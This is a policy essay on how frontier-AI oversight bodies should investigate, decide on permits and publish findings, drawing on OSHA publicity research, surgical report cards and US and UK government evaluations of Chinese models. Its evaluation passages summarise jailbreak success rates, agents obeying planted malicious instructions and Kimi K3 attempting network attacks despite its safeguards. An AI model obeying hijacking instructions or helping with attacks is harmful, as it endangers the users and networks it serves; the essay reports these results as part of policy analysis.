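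The strongest argument for having one agency both investigate and decide on permits is that few people can investigate a frontier model. Two agencies would compete for them and would lose some knowledge when one handed its work to the other. A permit official can also refuse to decide until the company answers, while a separate investigator needs a subpoena. In an emergency, explaining the evidence to a second agency could waste days.

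American law generally lets the same agency investigate a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a medical licensing board could do both in a doctor's case without automatically violating the Constitution. The Administrative Procedure Act is stricter in formal hearings, where it usually bars staff who investigated a case from helping to decide it, except when a company is applying for its first license. The same rule would suit AI permits. Investigators could work closely with officials on a first application but should not help decide whether to revoke a permit.

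The FRONTIER Act separates the verifier from the Secretary, but the Secretary still issues the order, chooses any hearing officer and makes the final decision. An independent hearing officer would be an easy improvement.

A separate investigator also needs a basis in law, because it would not be very independent if the body that issues permits could close it down. The Canary Institute paper describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate major computer attacks. The board published a useful inquiry into a break-in at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena power and existed only under an executive order. The administration dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating attacks on telephone companies.

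Having separate agencies investigate and decide on permits is worth the extra cost for revocations and serious incidents, when officials may have their own mistakes to hide. For ordinary applications, one agency could do both jobs with different staff.

### Binding findings

Officials can ignore advice. In 2026, CAISI appears to have tested a frontier model days before it went offline, but its evaluations had little influence on what happened, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article attributes the decision to a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. If an adverse finding had automatic consequences, lobbying would matter less, and companies would know those consequences in advance.

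But investigators establish facts, and a permit decision also depends on how much risk the public should accept. In the example, the right response to the same adverse report ranged from granting the permit to refusing it. An investigator who had to refuse every system with an adverse report would refuse 95 acceptable systems for every 40 unacceptable ones. Companies would also fight harder over each finding, and investigators might soften their wording to avoid causing a ban.

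The state of the science is another obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal regime, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or even the ability to help with weapons. It adds that the proposal would leave CAISI to develop these methods later with the companies they would be used to assess. Until better methods exist, a binding finding could make one team's choice of test legally binding.

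A finding can influence a decision without being binding. Under the US Endangered Species Act, wildlife experts give other agencies an opinion on whether a project would endanger a species. An agency can reject the opinion, but it needs good reasons and risks penalties if it is wrong. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court said such opinions have a "powerful coercive effect."

An AI law could similarly require the permit authority to answer each finding in writing, with its reasons. An adverse finding that reached a stated level of confidence would automatically pause the system's release for, say, 30 days, while the authority decided what to do. If the harm in the example is $100 billion and the pause costs $2 billion, waiting after an adverse report is worth about $5.0 billion more than refusing. Since 13.5% of designated systems would receive such a report, an automatic pause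 would be better than an automatic refusal by:

0.135 × 5.0 ≈ $0.68 billion for each designated system

This estimate assumes that the authority could settle the question during the pause. If not, it would have to decide with the evidence it had. To suspend a system already in use, the authority would also need separate evidence of urgent danger, because even a short suspension could cut off hospitals and other customers that depend on the model.

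## How published reports affect public debate

A report can matter even when no permit depends on it. Since 2025 the US government has evaluated several Chinese AI models that it could not have kept off the internet, because their developers are in China and publish the weights. Evaluations like these can reduce danger only if readers act on them, and four groups of readers might:

- Buyers and users can choose a different model or add protections of their own.
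- Legislators can base a law on tested facts instead of on what companies tell them.
- Other developers can fix their own weaknesses before officials write about them.
- Journalists, researchers and rival companies can check whether officials test well and treat similar systems alike.

### Naming unsafe workplaces

The most striking evidence that publicity deters other companies comes from workplace safety. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so companies could not aim for a penalty just below it.

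In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used OSHA's penalty cutoff for press releases as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA's rule called for a press release only about the first. For workplaces just above and just below the cutoff, Johnson compared what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometers. If the neighbors of publicized workplaces had fewer violations, publicity was the likely reason.

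OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, and inspectors then found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at nearby workplaces. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of an actual press release:

0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Nearby workplaces otherwise averaged about 2.3 violations, so this is a 73% drop. The effect shrank with distance, but workplaces within 50 kilometers still had 0.66 fewer violations.

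The true effect could be much smaller than 73%, as Johnson's margin of error includes a fall of as little as 19%. The published paper equates one press release with 210 extra inspections, while Johnson's conservative estimate in a 2017 draft was at least 40. Even 40 is a lot for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of workplaces each year.

The effect also depended on who could use the information. In areas with strong unions, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometers, but in areas with weak unions it made no measurable difference. Johnson concludes that employers improved because they feared costly demands from their workers. Customers can apply pressure too. Starbucks dropped a flavoring supplier a week after OSHA publicized the supplier's violations, according to Duke Sanford School of Public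 Policy.

Corporate customers, investors, and engineers who could easily find another job might have leverage over an AI developer, but they have much less over one that gives away its model weights. Publicity also deters a company only if the company thinks officials might write about it next. An American developer has little reason to expect that if its government publishes critical reports only on Chinese models.

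### Surgeons and the sickest patients

Publicity can also encourage the wrong behavior. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Surgeons could lower their published death rates by operating better or by turning away patients who were likely to die.

In 2003 the economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They found that surgery had shifted toward healthier patients. On balance, care used more resources and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein had earlier surveyed Pennsylvania's heart surgeons, and 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

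Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons may not have trusted the adjustment. Researchers still disagree about the overall effect. New York's own analysts reported that adjusted death rates fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992.

An AI developer has even more control over its record than a surgeon does, because it can decide which tests to run. Investigators can reduce this problem by also listing the important tests the developer never ran.

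### The American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic.

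| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Openly malicious requests, using a common *jailbreak* (a trick that gets around a model's safety training) | R1-0528 answered 94%, and the American models 8% |
| Malicious instructions meant to hijack an AI agent | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on American frontier models |
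| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |
| Cost at a similar level of performance | One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 |

CAISI evaluated more Chinese models as they improved. It found heavy censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when the model was tested in Chinese, but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the next major report, from May 2026. In it, CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

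Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, reported on the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

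The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary customer could get those models to do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single 41-task benchmark, and they labeled the assessment preliminary.

### National rivalry

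Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates." That is an odd way to introduce a safety test. The evaluation also listed low adoption among DeepSeek's weaknesses, although low adoption does not make a model more dangerous.

Chinese commentators have made the same complaint about other American claims. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) reprints a translated report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In their introduction, the translators call the report a product of confrontational thinking and say that Americans use such "security threats" to lobby for suppressing China. When the US Treasury Secretary suggested that Chinese developers had copied American models, Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety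 over China's AI rise* (2026) quoted a Chinese researcher who blamed a "technological hegemony mindset." Global Times is a state newspaper and, like Lutnick, has an interest in the dispute.

A report's headline can go further than its data. For example, CAISI's headline was that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but its evidence was only that one American model was cheaper at a similar level of performance. A little over a year later, two House committees found that low cost was a main reason for American companies to adopt Chinese models. Both findings could be right, since prices and models change quickly and some companies run downloaded models on their own computers. But a buyer who relied on CAISI's headline in late 2026 could have been badly misled.

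There is a good defense of the technical work. Some findings did not fit a story of Chinese propaganda, such as how little censorship there was in Kimi K2 Thinking's English answers. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's admission that V4 trails the frontier, by an estimated three to six months compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. British officials, who had less reason to praise American companies, shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 assessment.

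The best defense is that anyone can download most of these models and repeat the public tests. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic, because it relied on evidence the company redacted. CAISI's private benchmarks are harder to check, but a researcher who doubted the 94% figure could run a similar test in an afternoon.

### What the evaluations changed

The evaluations do not seem to have deterred many users. CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January, and AP (2026) found in July that Chinese models were still becoming more popular in the United States. The models might have spread even faster without the evaluations, but there is no comparison group like Johnson's to test this.

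An older case suggests that buyers may ignore a warning when doing so saves them money and other people bear much of the risk. In 2012, the House intelligence committee publicly warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later created a $5 billion program to replace it.

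Legislators have used the findings more. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. He asked how the Commerce Department would prevent similar problems with future Chinese models.

On November 20, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, published a longer report after a seven-month inquiry. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced it and described its scope, including where Chinese models come from and how American companies acquire them. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings.

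The chairmen cited NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to support their argument that Chinese hacking ability had become a serious danger. According to House Homeland Security Committee (2026), NIST had identified a Zhipu model as the most capable at hacking of any model with downloadable weights. In July, CAISI and its British partner had given Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that ranking "as of June 2026" and reported that Kimi K3 had since beaten it. If the chairmen meant GLM-5.2, the ranking was out of date.

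Their most alarming claim came from an unnamed American frontier developer, which had reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The developer may well be right, but it competes with Zhipu. When a government office publishes less, legislators who want facts they can cite in public have to rely more on companies with something to gain.

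The report recommends barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It also calls for an American alternative and for companies to keep better track of which models they run. CAISI's evaluations were only one influence on these proposals, and it is impossible to tell how much they mattered. The evaluations' clearest contribution was to provide facts that members of both parties could quote.

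### Publishing trends without names

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined results from more than 30 models that the institute had tested since late 2023, and did not rank developers or single out a system. The institute reported, for example, that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It also compared two models released six months apart. Testers needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on the first model for a wide range of harmful requests, and more than seven hours to find one for the second.

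| Reader | What CAISI's named evaluations offer | What the UK's combined trends offer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A reason to avoid or protect a particular model | A general sense of the risk |
| Legislator | Evidence about named foreign companies | Evidence of how fast the whole field is changing |
| Other developers | A warning that they could be next, if officials apply it to everyone | Little pressure, since nobody is embarrassed |
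| Outside checker | Figures to repeat on the same model | Figures that are hard to match to any model |

The jailbreak comparison is encouraging because it shows how much safeguards can improve in six months. A legislator considering minimum standards could use it without knowing the models' names, but a hospital choosing between the two would want to know which one took 10 minutes to jailbreak, which a combined report leaves out.

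The British approach makes it easier for companies to cooperate, because competitors cannot immediately use a bad result in their advertising. It also makes it harder for ministers to use the results to boast about national champions. Combined reports suit routine testing, but they are a poor way to publish an investigation into one worrying system, since leaving out its name would defeat most of the purpose.

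### The case for publishing by default

A rule of default publication would require an authority to publish every completed investigation unless someone gave a specific reason to withhold part of it. The argument for this rule has five premises.

1. Many people besides the permit authority have to make decisions that depend on how dangerous a system is.
2. They often cannot get equally good evidence for themselves.
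3. Published findings change what some of them do.
4. Companies and officials both have reasons to hide findings that embarrass them.
5. Most of the harm from publication comes from particular details, which investigators can remove.
6. So investigators should publish their findings by default, and anyone who wants to withhold something should have to justify it.

The first premise is easy to accept, since a hospital has to choose its software and Congress has to decide whether to pass a law. The second is true of closed models but less true of downloadable ones, which a large company can test itself. Members of Congress may also have trouble getting answers. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the Office of Rep. Greg Casar complained that both companies had given only some of the information that dozens of members requested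 in August.

The third premise is the least certain. Johnson's study gives good evidence that publicity can change behavior, but only where someone could impose consequences for bad publicity. Nobody has run a similar study on AI developers, and the spread of Chinese models in the United States suggests that buyers often care more about price.

Events in 2026 strongly support the fourth premise. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report in June that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out in July. But according to Khanna, CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on content manipulation, which covers propaganda and censorship. The gap was noticeable because earlier evaluations had included those results.

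The administration has been just as reluctant to release documents about its own voluntary AI testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the framework and reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents.

The fifth premise is true of working attack methods and trade secrets, which an authority can redact. It is less true when the finding itself is dangerous. If investigators name a downloadable model that can help make a pathogen, a terrorist can learn from the report which model to use. In that rare case, an authority should first warn the people who can reduce the danger, and publish the name later, if at all.

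A presumption also works better than a published cutoff like "we report on any model that scores above 50." OSHA's cutoff worked partly because companies did not know about it. AI developers would soon learn their cutoff and design models to stay below it, as they could with a compute threshold.

### Alarm and false reassurance

Readers may take an adverse report as proof that a system is dangerous. In the previous section's example, 95 of the 135 adverse reports were about acceptable systems. If an authority published all 135 with the headline "dangerous model found," it would unfairly damage the reputations of about 70% of the systems it named.

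This is a serious objection to careless publication, but a weaker one to publishing a report that gives the probability, because a reader who learns that there is a 30% chance of serious danger has learned something true and useful. Reports also need to give the rates behind a comparison. NIST's summary says that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American agents to obey malicious instructions, but omits both rates. DeepSeek's rate would be 6% if the American rate were 0.5%, but 60% if the American rate were 5%, and a buyer would then need much stronger protections.

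False reassurance can be worse than alarm because it gives people no reason to look again. The Kimi K3 assessment opened with the finding that the model performed "significantly below" the best American models. That was accurate, but a reader who stopped there would not have learned that the model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without human help. The model made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could have been anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

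Publishing quickly makes both mistakes more likely. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major model release, according to Huxiu. CAISI and its British partner spent seven days testing Kimi K3 and could still run only a few hacking tests. A 72-hour notice could be useful if it clearly listed what officials had not yet tested and a fuller report followed.

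### Political control

Officials who choose which reports to publish can favor their friends. If they published every weakness in a foreign model but withheld those in a domestic one, each report might be accurate but the collection would be misleading. They can also put pressure on testers. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence.

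This objection is a stronger argument against giving officials discretion than against publishing. The June order shows that politicians can control a testing office by silencing it, which is harder for outsiders to detect than a biased report. If the law required publication, politicians would at least have to break it publicly to silence the office. The authority should also use the same tests and report format for domestic and foreign models, and leave ministers' comments out of the report.

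Support for publication comes from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Khanna, a Democrat, asked in August why CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results.

### Candor

Developers may tell investigators less if they expect the information to appear in the press. The risk is greatest when testing is voluntary. Transformer reports that CAISI had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and that the Commerce Department removed the details from its website in May without explanation. If publication had caused those companies to withdraw, the government might have learned less about the most capable American models.

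The objection does not apply to tests of downloadable models, since DeepSeek could not have stopped CAISI from testing R1. It is also weaker when investigators have legal powers, but those powers do not force a developer to look for problems. A developer that feared publicity might stop running the tests most likely to find something alarming, much as some heart surgeons avoided the sickest patients.

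An authority can reduce that fear by publishing voluntary reports of near misses only as part of combined trends, as the British institute does with its test results. It would still name a system once investigators had confirmed a serious finding, and would say so if the developer had found the problem first and reported it promptly.
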